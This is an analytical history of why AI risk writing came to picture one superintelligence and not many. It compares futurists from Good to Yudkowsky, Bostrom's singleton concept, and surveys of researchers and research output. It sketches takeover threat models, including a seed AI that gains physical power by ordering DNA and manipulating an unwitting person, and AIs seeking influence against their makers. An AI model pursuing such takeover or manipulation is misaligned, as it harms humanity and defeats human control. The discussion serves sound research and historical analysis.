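# Why a single superintelligence, and not many, became the standard picture in AI risk thought

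## The rival pictures of superintelligence that futurists drew

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually discuss a single superintelligence that pursues something its makers did not intend and takes control of the world. *Single-agent framing* is the habit of treating AI risk as a problem about one superintelligent system with its own goals. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers.

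Between the 1980s and the 2000s, several futurists published detailed accounts of a world with superhuman machines, and most of them described a world of many minds. Hans Moravec wrote about competing robot companies, Robin Hanson about an economy of copied people, Ray Kurzweil about humans who merge with their machines, and Eric Drexler about rival powers in a technology race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began publishing on the subject around 2000, expected one self-improving program to determine everyone's future. A future like Yudkowsky's, in which one actor holds decisive power, later became commonly known as *unipolar*. If several or many actors hold comparable power, the future is called *multipolar*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's word *singleton* covers any single actor with decisive power, whether it is a machine, a state or a world government.

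### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument behind most of these accounts comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Those could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He concluded that the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition appears in the full sentence, which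 Gizmodo reprinted, but is often left out when the sentence is quoted.

That condition is an early form of the problem researchers now call *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Good had already written more bluntly in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important task was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

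Good's argument leaves the number of machines open. The 1965 version focuses on the *first* ultraintelligent machine, but that machine goes on to design others, and in 1959 Good wrote of machines in the plural. So did Turing, who in 1951 expected "the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes that line in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good's reasoning describes how machines might use their intelligence to create greater intelligence, and it applies equally well to one machine in one laboratory and to a thousand machines in fifty.

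### Worlds with many minds

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to catch up with people gradually and visibly. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, estimated that imitating a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected the hardware in less than fifty. Robots would pass through four generations of about a decade each, with roughly the abilities of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and, between 2030 and 2040, a human. *Mind Children* (1988) had predicted humanlike performance in forty years on a ten-thousand-dollar computer. Ten years after that book, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, again predicted it in forty years, but on a thousand-dollar computer.

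In Moravec's account, by the middle of the twenty-first century fully automated companies do all the productive work and compete for the business of a retired human race, which lives on the taxes they pay. Only humans can ever vote. Rivals can take a company's customers, and voters can tax it. Its makers also build corporate law into its motives so that it has no desire to cheat, although Moravec expected some "creative interpretations" that would take a period of tuning to fix. Antitrust clauses make an overgrown company split into competing parts. "Police" clauses require law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw, by refusing it services or by force.

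In Moravec's picture, the restraints loosen beyond Earth. The beings he called "Exes" are either company divisions whose parent firms have failed or humans who have given up their legal humanity for the freedom to enhance themselves. They spread through the solar system and redesign themselves as they please. They trade, merge, split and occasionally fight, and neighbours are likely to absorb any that fall behind. Reputation partly replaces the law they had on Earth, because immortal beings with enormous memories will avoid known cheats.

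In Moravec's picture, humanity ends. *Mind Children* describes a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), Moravec granted that machines could displace people from existence "rather quickly" but said he was not very alarmed. "Tame" superintelligences might support people for a while, like children caring for elderly parents, but he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He could be calm about this because he saw the machines as heirs, which a review in The Futurist (1999) quotes *Robot* as saying will "share our goals and values". That expectation is the weak point of the picture, because Moravec also expected the laws built into the machines to matter less in space, as the machines altered themselves with no human voters to direct them. The main reasons he gave for expecting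 decency to survive are habit and the commercial value of a good name.

Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research and later became an economist at George Mason University, also pictured a future with many artificial minds, but he started from a different assumption. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing intelligence from scratch turns out to be very hard, and that people learn to copy it first. Researchers model small units of the brain well enough to predict their behaviour, then record every unit and connection in a particular person's brain and run the whole model on a computer. The result is an "upload", which acts as that person would. Nobody needs to understand how the brain works at any higher level, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works.

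Uploads can be copied like any software, and Hanson worked out the economic consequences. Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can start out in debt for its own hardware. As long as wages stay above that level, more copies follow. A few lawyers who reason this way are enough to push the wage for contract law down to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers may then be copies of the same woman. Lenders look for capable people who value life even when it is hard and will work for little, so those values spread. Total wealth grows, and ordinary people who own shares can stop working and still get richer, but people with only their labour to sell lose out.

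Hanson imagined a world of billions of uploads, and calculated that billions could live in a single high-rise, in bodies seven millimetres tall that think and move about 260 times faster than human ones. Debts, law and competition from other copies restrain each of them. He considered whether uploads might seize everything by force, and compared this with short people rising up one night to kill the tall. Most societies contain groups that could take over if they coordinated. They rarely do, because a member of one victorious group may belong to the next group of victims, and because people in an integrated society have friends and business on the other side. Hanson therefore advised letting uploads live, lend and trade among everyone else, and a footnote extended the reasoning to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. He worried more about ordinary people failing to diversify their assets before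 wages drop, pirates stealing a copy and torturing millions of duplicates into slave labour, and political panic delaying the change and so making it more sudden. He did not count the falling wealth of each copy as a harm to the people copied, since they had chosen many poorer copies over a single richer one.

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation) keeps the same structure and adds detail about the cities, work habits and family life of the copies, most of whom descend from a small number of very productive people. In a talk of the same name, Hanson explained why brain copies should come first. AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field typically told him that it had progressed 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in that time, which implies that the full distance would take two to four centuries. AI has since progressed far faster than that.

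Like Moravec, the American inventor Kurzweil expected computing to keep getting cheaper, but in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted that people would become machines rather than retire. In the later book, he predicted that the first computers able to pass for human in conversation would arrive in 2029 and that the "singularity", a period of change too fast for unenhanced people to follow, would come in 2045. Between those dates, microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect neurons to outside hardware, and people would do more and more of their thinking on that hardware until the biological part was negligible.

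The superintelligences in Kurzweil's world are hard to count, because it has billions of enhanced people as well as programs modelled on human brains, and minds that run on computers can merge and separate again. It has no separate faction of machines that could take over from humanity. Kurzweil did worry about engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and hostile AI. He conceded that no purely technical safeguard against hostile AI would be certain to work, and relied on the close merger of humans and machines, because intelligence that grows inside human bodies and institutions should reflect human values. A sceptic can reply that human values have produced plenty of tyrants, and that some tyrants would presumably be enhanced too.

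Drexler differs from the other futurists in this section because *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about a manufacturing technology, the "assembler", a molecular machine that builds objects atom by atom. AI would design what assemblers make. Drexler started from EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that had devised winning fleets for a war game and new electronic components, and imagined successors that engineers would only have to give a goal. With assembler-built hardware, a device the size of a coffee mug could think a million times faster than a brain and would finish a year of one engineer's design work every ten seconds. Technology would then advance "in a brief time" until many fields reached the limits set by natural law, where progress would stop.

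Drexler placed these systems in the hands of competing companies and governments. Japan had announced an $850 million programme in advanced computing, the United States a $600 million military one, and Moscow a smaller effort. A country that stopped would only let others take the lead, and Drexler thought that only an immensely powerful world state could halt AI research everywhere, a cure "of bloodcurdling danger". Rival powers therefore restrain one another, but that restraint may fail. AI able to do engineering could upset the military balance by "giving one side a sudden, massive lead", so Drexler goes on to ask what a "leading force" should do with its advantage. Drexler also mentioned that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence", and that a system with both technical skill and a grasp of human wishes would be a "genie machine" of the kind Arabian legend warns about.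 But the danger the chapter describes most concretely is people using AI for conquest. Drexler's later work on AI risk, which the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists as Comprehensive AI Services, again treats advanced AI more as a collection of capabilities than as a single mind.

### One machine that settles the future

Yudkowsky adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but pictured it producing one superintelligence instead of many. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's 1965 paper. It states that the purpose of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion. The main early texts are *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) and a chapter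 on AI in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Yudkowsky's scenarios begin with a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility of a *fast takeoff*, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or a few months, which would leave the world little time to respond. In a 2008 chapter, he sketched how the program might gain physical power without an army. It might work out which proteins it wanted, order the DNA for them by mail from commercial laboratories, and persuade an unsuspecting person to mix the results into a first generation of molecular machines. In this scenario, one AI alone controls the technology that Drexler had described.

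After that, no rival, law or market limits what the machine does, only its goals. If the goals are wrong, everyone dies, even if the machine bears no malice, because it has another use for the atoms people are made of. If they are right, the outcome is still the work of one machine. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described a possible "Sysop", a benevolent superintelligence that would manage the solar system's matter much as an operating system manages a computer, and would prevent the solar system's inhabitants from harming one another. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposes that such a machine work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act on that. Yudkowsky's programmers might get only one attempt to set the goals, whereas Moravec's voters could correct a badly drafted corporate law after some company had exploited it.

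| Futurist | How many powerful minds | What limits any one of them | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Left open | The machine's docility | People fail to give machines the aim of serving them |
| Moravec | Many robot firms, later an ecology of "Exes" | Competition, taxes, built-in law, joint policing, reputation | Machines replace humanity, which Moravec accepts |
| Hanson | Billions of copies of relatively few people | Wage competition, debt, law, ties to the rest of society | Wages collapse; segregated uploads may rebel |
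| Kurzweil | Billions of enhanced people and programs, with blurred borders | The parallel growth of all the others | Misuse of biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI |
| Drexler | Many AI systems in the hands of rival powers | Rival powers, natural law | One side gains a sudden military lead |
| Yudkowsky | One | Its own goals | The goals are wrong and humanity dies |

### Where the pictures part

The multipolar writers all pictured many powerful AIs rather than one, but they had less in common than that suggests. Hanson modeled a market with supply, demand and a wage, and asked where it would settle. Kurzweil described a merger of humans and machines, in which the question of who controls whom loses its meaning. Drexler wrote about a technology base and left most of the choices to people. Many of the AI systems in *Engines of Creation* are barely agents, since an engineer states a goal and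 sorts through the designs they produce. Moravec's companies are full agents, and although he described the most elaborate checks and balances of the group, he expected the human species to disappear.

Having many minds, then, did not guarantee that humans would be safe or that the transition would be slow. The leap Drexler described is about as abrupt as anything in Yudkowsky's early writing, and Hanson called the arrival of uploads a "sharp transition". Drexler also allowed for a nearly unipolar result, with a human power in charge.

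In the 1993 essay, Moravec also allowed that accident or malice could occasionally produce a robot or corporation "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", which is close to what Yudkowsky feared. Moravec treated this as a crime problem for the other companies to suppress. Hanson similarly answered the fear of revolt by arguing that a rebel who needs allies, and who has to live among the survivors, has reasons to behave. Both answers assume that no single mind can outgrow all the others combined before they act. Yudkowsky thought that one could, Hanson thought it very unlikely, and in 2008 the two argued about it for weeks on the blog they shared.

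## How far the single agent came to dominate, and in what sense

Yudkowsky's position in that argument became the better known of the two, but how far it came to dominate depends on the measure. A scenario can dominate in *belief* if specialists think it is the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe, in *research* if it determines which problems they study, and in *telling* if it is the story people repeat. It can dominate in one of these senses without the others. A researcher might think war is the most likely AI catastrophe, spend every working day studying the behaviour of one language model, and still describe a single runaway machine when a relative asks about the job.

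### Belief

The best evidence of what researchers believed is a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied (56%). The organisations included university centres, the funder Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). Everyone in the sample already worked on the dangers of AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

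Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked the respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The respondents then estimated how likely each of five scenarios, or "other", was to have been the cause. The three named the lone-AI scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book, and took two more from "What failure looks like", an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

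| Scenario | What brings about the catastrophe | Mean probability, given an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Several AIs, which training has accidentally made influence-seeking, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue easily measured targets in place of what people care about, and people lose influence for good | 18% |
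| War | Humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse | 15–18% |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to do harm | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The ranges for war and misuse come from the published summary. A later breakdown, based on a draft of the full paper, puts the two together at only 26%. The averages need not add up to 100%, because the surveyors told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

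The lone superintelligence was one scenario among several in these figures. Both of the Christiano scenarios involve more than one AI, and together they drew 34%, about twice as much as the lone superintelligence. The gap may be a little smaller, since a few people who chose "other" described variations on the three takeover scenarios, including the lone superintelligence. The medians were lower than the means and even closer together, between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other".

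The respondents disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them gave the lone superintelligence 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario, including this one, got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and nearly two thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Answers for the lone superintelligence were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. That figure would have been about 28 if the sample had consisted of six equal camps, each certain of its own option, so opinions were spread out rather than split into opposing camps. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

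All these probabilities are conditional on an AI catastrophe. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 post about the survey on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the median respondent put the chance of such a catastrophe at roughly 10%. Someone who accepted that estimate and gave the lone superintelligence its average share of the risk would put the overall probability of a catastrophe caused by one at 1.6%.

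Belief in the lone superintelligence had probably been higher before the survey. Of those who answered, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for it since their first year in the field. This is the closest thing to a measurement of its earlier dominance, but it has two weaknesses. Respondents were relying on memory, and their estimates for all the scenarios had to add up to a fixed total. Almost all the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey, so respondents could have lowered their estimate for the lone superintelligence to make room for them, without finding any fault in the argument for it. Earlier surveys measured how likely people thought a bad outcome was, but not how they thought it would come about, so nobody knows how high belief in the lone superintelligence was at its peak.

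No later survey appears to offer specialists the same choice. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) listed just two surveys of safety and governance specialists as of May that year. Two exercises in 2025 and 2026 address related questions but do not distinguish one AI from many.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. Under business as usual, they gave AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, where catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That risk did not make the top five for severity, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the race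 between developers. "Multi-agent risks", such as collusion between AIs or failures that spread from one to the next, were a separate entry. But the entry on conflicting goals refers to "AI systems" and covers one rogue system or many, so a takeover by several misaligned AIs could go under either heading. The study shows that many-AI problems are no longer a fringe interest, because 109 of the experts claimed knowledge of multi-agent risks, against 125 for AI with conflicting goals.

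The other exercise was a poll in February 2026 of people attending a small meeting for leaders in existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Its definition of human-level AI, "an AI system (or collection of systems)", covers both one system and many. Asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for "AI-enabled human takeover", for instance a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. On takeover by misaligned AI, they leaned very slightly towards fewer resources. Critics in the discussion below the results complained that the organisers had drawn attendees mostly from one circle of opinion and had put memos on human takeover on the reading list. Even so, the answer shows why single-agent framing and a unipolar future need to be kept separate, since a permanent dictatorship would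 be unipolar even if the AI in it did exactly what its owner said.

Expecting a single power is also different from wanting one. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of spreading advanced AI among many projects, notes that people often put forward the extreme unipolar scenario because they think it is safer as well as more likely. But the two views don't always go together. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether competition in a multipolar world would destroy more than 90% of the value that could otherwise survive. Some commenters strongly agreed, and others replied that capable AIs could negotiate on their owners' behalf. Dawn Drescher, one of those who agreed, assumed that the world was heading for many powers and dreaded it.

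### Research

Nobody seems to have sorted AI safety research into work on one agent and work on many. But two counts of this research include a category for multi-agent safety, and it is tiny in both.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each in the one category that fitted best. Of these, 31 were about better ways of training models on human feedback, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's reasoning from its internal workings. None was about the safety of interactions between AI systems. DeepMind did publish on how artificial agents interact, but not as safety research. Delaney and colleagues doubted that the companies would gain much more incentive to study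 the subject, and listed it as an area that might need outside funding.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to summer 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. Of those, 45 (1.9%) were on multi-agent safety, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training.

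These counts are good evidence that researchers neglected interactions between AI systems, but hardly any evidence that they were preoccupied with a single machine conquering the world. If the idea of a lone superintelligence had shaped the research agenda, one would expect many papers about an AI that deceives its makers and seizes control, or about the mathematics of an ideal agent. The conference count includes 34 papers on scheming and deception and 27 on agent foundations, the theory of such ideal agents, and each total is smaller than the one for multi-agent work. Most of the remaining work is about how to train a single model, inspect it or stop users from misusing it, and would be just as useful in a world with a thousand competing AIs.

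Delaney and colleagues also found no papers from the three companies on controlling untrusted AIs, and only one on building deliberately misaligned models to test safety methods. Both subjects matter a good deal to anyone who fears a single deceptive system. A topic could be missing from corporate publications because it was new, or because the company kept the work private.

Neither count covers the years when the picture formed. About three quarters of the conference papers date from 2025 and 2026. Counting conference papers also leaves out the forum posts, reports and unpublished drafts in which much safety research appears, and in which nearly all of it appeared in the 2000s. The evidence for the earlier period is mostly testimony. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) remarks that academics had generally paid less attention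 to competition among several AIs. Wu gives no figures, and the remark helps justify the dissertation's topic. Wu's references are better evidence, because Wu took most of the case for a single dominant AI, which the dissertation argues against, from one chapter of Bostrom's book.

### Telling

The single superintelligence dominates most clearly in how people describe AI risk, though the evidence for this is remarks and habits of speech rather than a count. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* calls the scenario the "classic" one "that started the field", and adds that concerns have since diversified a lot. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett named the scenario after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but expressed regret about the name in a footnote. They wrote that the book described many scenarios, but that they thought this was the one most people remembered. They also noted that it had received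 far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although their own respondents rated it about equal to them.

Of seven AI takeover scenarios circulating among specialists in 2021, five ended with many AI systems holding power. Those five were described mostly in blog posts, while the single superintelligence was the subject of a well-known book.

A recent critique shows how dominant the picture of a single superintelligence has been. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) opens by saying that for decades people have heralded the singularity as a "single, titanic mind" that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. The three Google researchers think this is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual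 brains. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which can copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. They would put as much effort into building institutions for those agents, modelled on courts and markets, as into the agents themselves. They warn that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist.

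Part of the evidence Evans and colleagues offer is that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in text before answering, produce something like a debate between different points of view, and that encouraging this debate makes the answers more accurate. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on how many powers there will be, because a model that debates internally and then acts on the conclusion is still one agent to everyone else. Evans and colleagues make a similar point when they note that a state or corporation contains many people yet acts as one body.

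Their account of the history is weaker than their forecast. They cite a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge for the word "singularity", and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for the mind that bootstraps itself. Neither text fits the description well. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might "wake up", a large network might do so together with its users, or people might become superhuman through closer links with computers or through biology. Kurzweil's world of billions of merging minds comes closest to a titanic mind in its final stage, when intelligence spreads through the matter of the universe, but that intelligence is a whole merged civilisation.

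Yudkowsky was the one who described a single program improving itself until nothing could oppose it. Evans and colleagues cite neither him nor Bostrom, nor Good, whose phrase "intelligence explosion" is in their title. They credit one school's picture to the whole singularity tradition, including an author whose forecast looks a good deal like their own. Their opening sentence is therefore an unreliable report of what futurists believed. It is better evidence of how the story was told, because three researchers arguing for a plural future assumed that their readers already pictured a single mind, and felt no need to show who that picture came from. The assumption also suited them, since a plural forecast looks newer if everyone before it expected one mind.

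### Four tests for an explanation

The single superintelligence therefore dominated to different degrees in popular accounts, among specialists and in research. It became the best-known story about AI risk and has largely remained so. Among specialists it was probably once the leading expectation, but by 2020 it had become one of several. In research, few people studied how AI systems affect one another.

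Writers have proposed several reasons why the single-agent picture became standard, among them Bostrom's idea of a singleton, the argument that the first superintelligence would outpace the rest, the habit of planning for the worst case, the convenience of modelling one agent, the influence of founders and funders, and the appeal of a story with one villain. Each is plausible, so it is too easy to accept them all, and four tests help to judge between them.

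Yudkowsky was describing a single decisive machine by 2001, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide public in 2014, and rival scenarios gained ground from about 2016. Anything that began after 2014 might therefore explain why the single-machine picture lasted, but not where it came from.

Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and knew the argument for a single winner well, but it did not persuade him. Moravec and Drexler had thought about superhuman machines for years without arriving at that argument. Christiano later wrote about many AIs from inside the community that Yudkowsky had helped to build. If a proposed cause of the single-agent picture's dominance should have affected these people as strongly as everyone else, the explanation also has to account for why it did not.

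An explanation may fit one kind of dominance and miss the others. For example, the convenience of studying one model at a time could account for what researchers publish without explaining why a newspaper reader pictures a single machine. A partial cause can still be real, but another cause is needed to explain the rest.

The hardest thing to establish is whether a cause was necessary, meaning that the picture would not have become standard without it. We can't rerun history, so the best substitute is to look for people or periods the cause did not reach. If novelists who had never heard of the Singularity Institute also wrote about one rebellious computer, the institute was not necessary for that story to spread. A cause can fail this test and still have mattered, because when several causes push the same way, removing any one of them may not change the result.

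## Bostrom's concept of a singleton

Bostrom's idea of a singleton is the easiest of the proposed causes to date because it came with a new word, which is older than the paper people usually cite for it. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, a message to Yudkowsky, defined a singleton as a power that "does not face any external competition" and answers only to physical nature and standards it sets itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form "in the non-distant future", and he mentioned a long, unfinished paper about it.

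The message dates from a two-week public discussion of Vinge's singularity on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by Hanson, lists 34 invitees, including Good, Drexler, Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Only 13 sent comments, so some invitees may never have seen Bostrom's term, but he was using it in this small circle seven years before he wrote his paper.

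Yudkowsky had misread Bostrom as predicting a "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom replied that a singleton has no rivals outside itself but could choose to run a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside. So even in 1998, the term described only the top level of a society, not how the levels below it were organized.

A year earlier, Bostrom had explored a related idea without using the word "singleton". Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, suggested that all sufficiently advanced civilisations might converge on the same behaviour. Superintelligent AIs could bring this about by seizing power, or by explaining their reasons so clearly that any government would agree. He also proposed a "track hypothesis", which holds that as people gain the power to reshape both the world and their own desires, the futures open to them shrink to one or a few. In his illustration, one of two zealous religions,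 rather than a machine, takes over the Earth with the help of drugs and implanted electrodes, then starts converting as much of the cosmos as it can into whatever it values. Bostrom discussed superintelligences in the plural, asking how they would communicate, whether they would disagree as much as humans do, and whether people could use one to control another.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published 2006) gives the definition that later writers use. A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. The universe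 could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or an uploaded human mind that had enhanced itself and taken over the world. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, every advanced culture comes to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counts the values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a moral code spreads until it covers everyone. The code tells its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, so once enough people follow it and can catch cheats, even those who don't believe in it benefit from joining. If the code is detailed enough to make the whole society act towards common goals, that society is a singleton.

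A singleton may also contain many kinds of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants may elect the people who run it. Bostrom imagined that a superintelligent machine in this role might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He warned against assuming that it would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large bureaucracy.

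Bostrom did not develop the concept of a singleton to describe the danger of hostile AI. The only superintelligent machine in the paper is friendly, and his worries about bad singletons draw on the ways states go wrong. A reader who knew only this paper would be more likely to think of the United Nations than of a runaway program. Bostrom did take the danger seriously elsewhere, and had placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a list of eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ranked by probability.

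### Why anyone would want one

According to Bostrom, all these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. In these problems, independent powers typically each do something harmful because holding back would only give a rival the advantage, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement. The clearest example is an arms race, which wastes money even if no war follows and could end in extinction if the weapons are based on nanotechnology.

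Hanson had modelled another case, a race to colonise space in which competing settlers burn up the "cosmic commons", resources they could all otherwise have used. Bostrom cited the model as a prediction of what happens without a singleton. He also wanted to avoid evolutionary outcomes that nobody would choose, which a singleton could do by changing which traits succeed. Competition favours whatever reproduces and spreads best, and he saw no firm reason to expect that to match what people value.

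The remaining problem on the list is extreme inequality. A state, an elite or a single person might gain a decisive technological advantage, "such as superintelligence or advanced molecular nanotechnology", and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Bostrom granted that the winner might then become a singleton, but thought that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Here he treats superintelligence as something a person or government has, like a weapon, so the danger comes from the owner's intentions.

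Bostrom also set out the main objection to a singleton, which is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. "All the eggs are in one basket," he wrote. In a divided world, other states survive when one goes bad, and Bostrom listed the protections this offers. Rivals can overtake a state that ruins its economy, or invade it. Its people can leave, its neighbours' inventions can filter in, and their prosperity can inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would remove all these protections. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce the risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside it. This answer is weak, because a singleton good enough to do this has the least need of the protection.

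Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" was that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, which he thought "more likely true than not". This was more cautious than his 1998 thesis, because he no longer claimed that it would happen fairly soon and treated permanence as a possibility that depended on surveillance and mind control. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central power, while better cryptography would hinder one. A catastrophe might also speed up the process, as the two world wars had led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

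The claim that the hypothesis is "more likely true than not" is weaker than it may sound, because the hypothesis has no deadline and a world in which everyone merely comes to agree would satisfy it. A person could hold it with 90% confidence, expect a singleton to form by treaty, and think a machine takeover almost impossible.

### Drexler's leading force and Yudkowsky's Sysop

One of the routes to a singleton in the 2005 paper does resemble the later picture. A single agency gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, then uses its superiority to stop others from catching up. Bostrom's footnote for this route cites only *Engines of Creation*. (His reference list dates the book to 1985, but the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, puts publication in the spring of 1986.)

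Drexler's book calls an agency with such a lead the "leading force". Drexler treated what it should do with its advantage as a question about how people should behave. Bostrom generalised the idea, arguing that whoever holds the lead, for whatever purpose, could permanently end the competition. Drexler, who put most of his emphasis on rival powers, thus supplied the step in the argument from a technical lead to world dominance. Similarly, Hanson supplied one of the reasons for wanting the competition to stop, although he expected billions of competing minds.

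Yudkowsky had meanwhile arrived at a singleton by a different argument. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001, dated 15 June) presented the Sysop, an AI caretaker of the solar system, as an outcome to hope for. The argument starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of uploaded minds live peacefully in many separate computer communities called polises. Yudkowsky did not find this peace believable, and argued that a world divided in this way fails whether attack or defence is stronger.

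If attack is stronger than defence, the danger grows as each new AI passes the human level and founds its own polis. Most of these AIs will be good and some will merely keep to themselves, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor and overpower everyone not already behind an existing superintelligence's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. For illustration, if each new AI had a 1% chance of being an aggressor, there would be about a 37% chance of no aggressor among the first hundred and under a 1% chance of none among the first five hundred. If defence is perfect, a ruling class inside a sealed polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop them. A Sysop underneath all the communities would solve both problems, because it would block the attack and the torture and could leave everything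 else alone.

The card argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the existing good AIs would do nothing about the next one. Moravec's law-abiding companies, by contrast, join forces against an outlaw, and a hundred established superintelligences might well be able to contain one newcomer. The argument about sealed polises is harder to answer, since neighbours cannot police a polis that nobody can break into.

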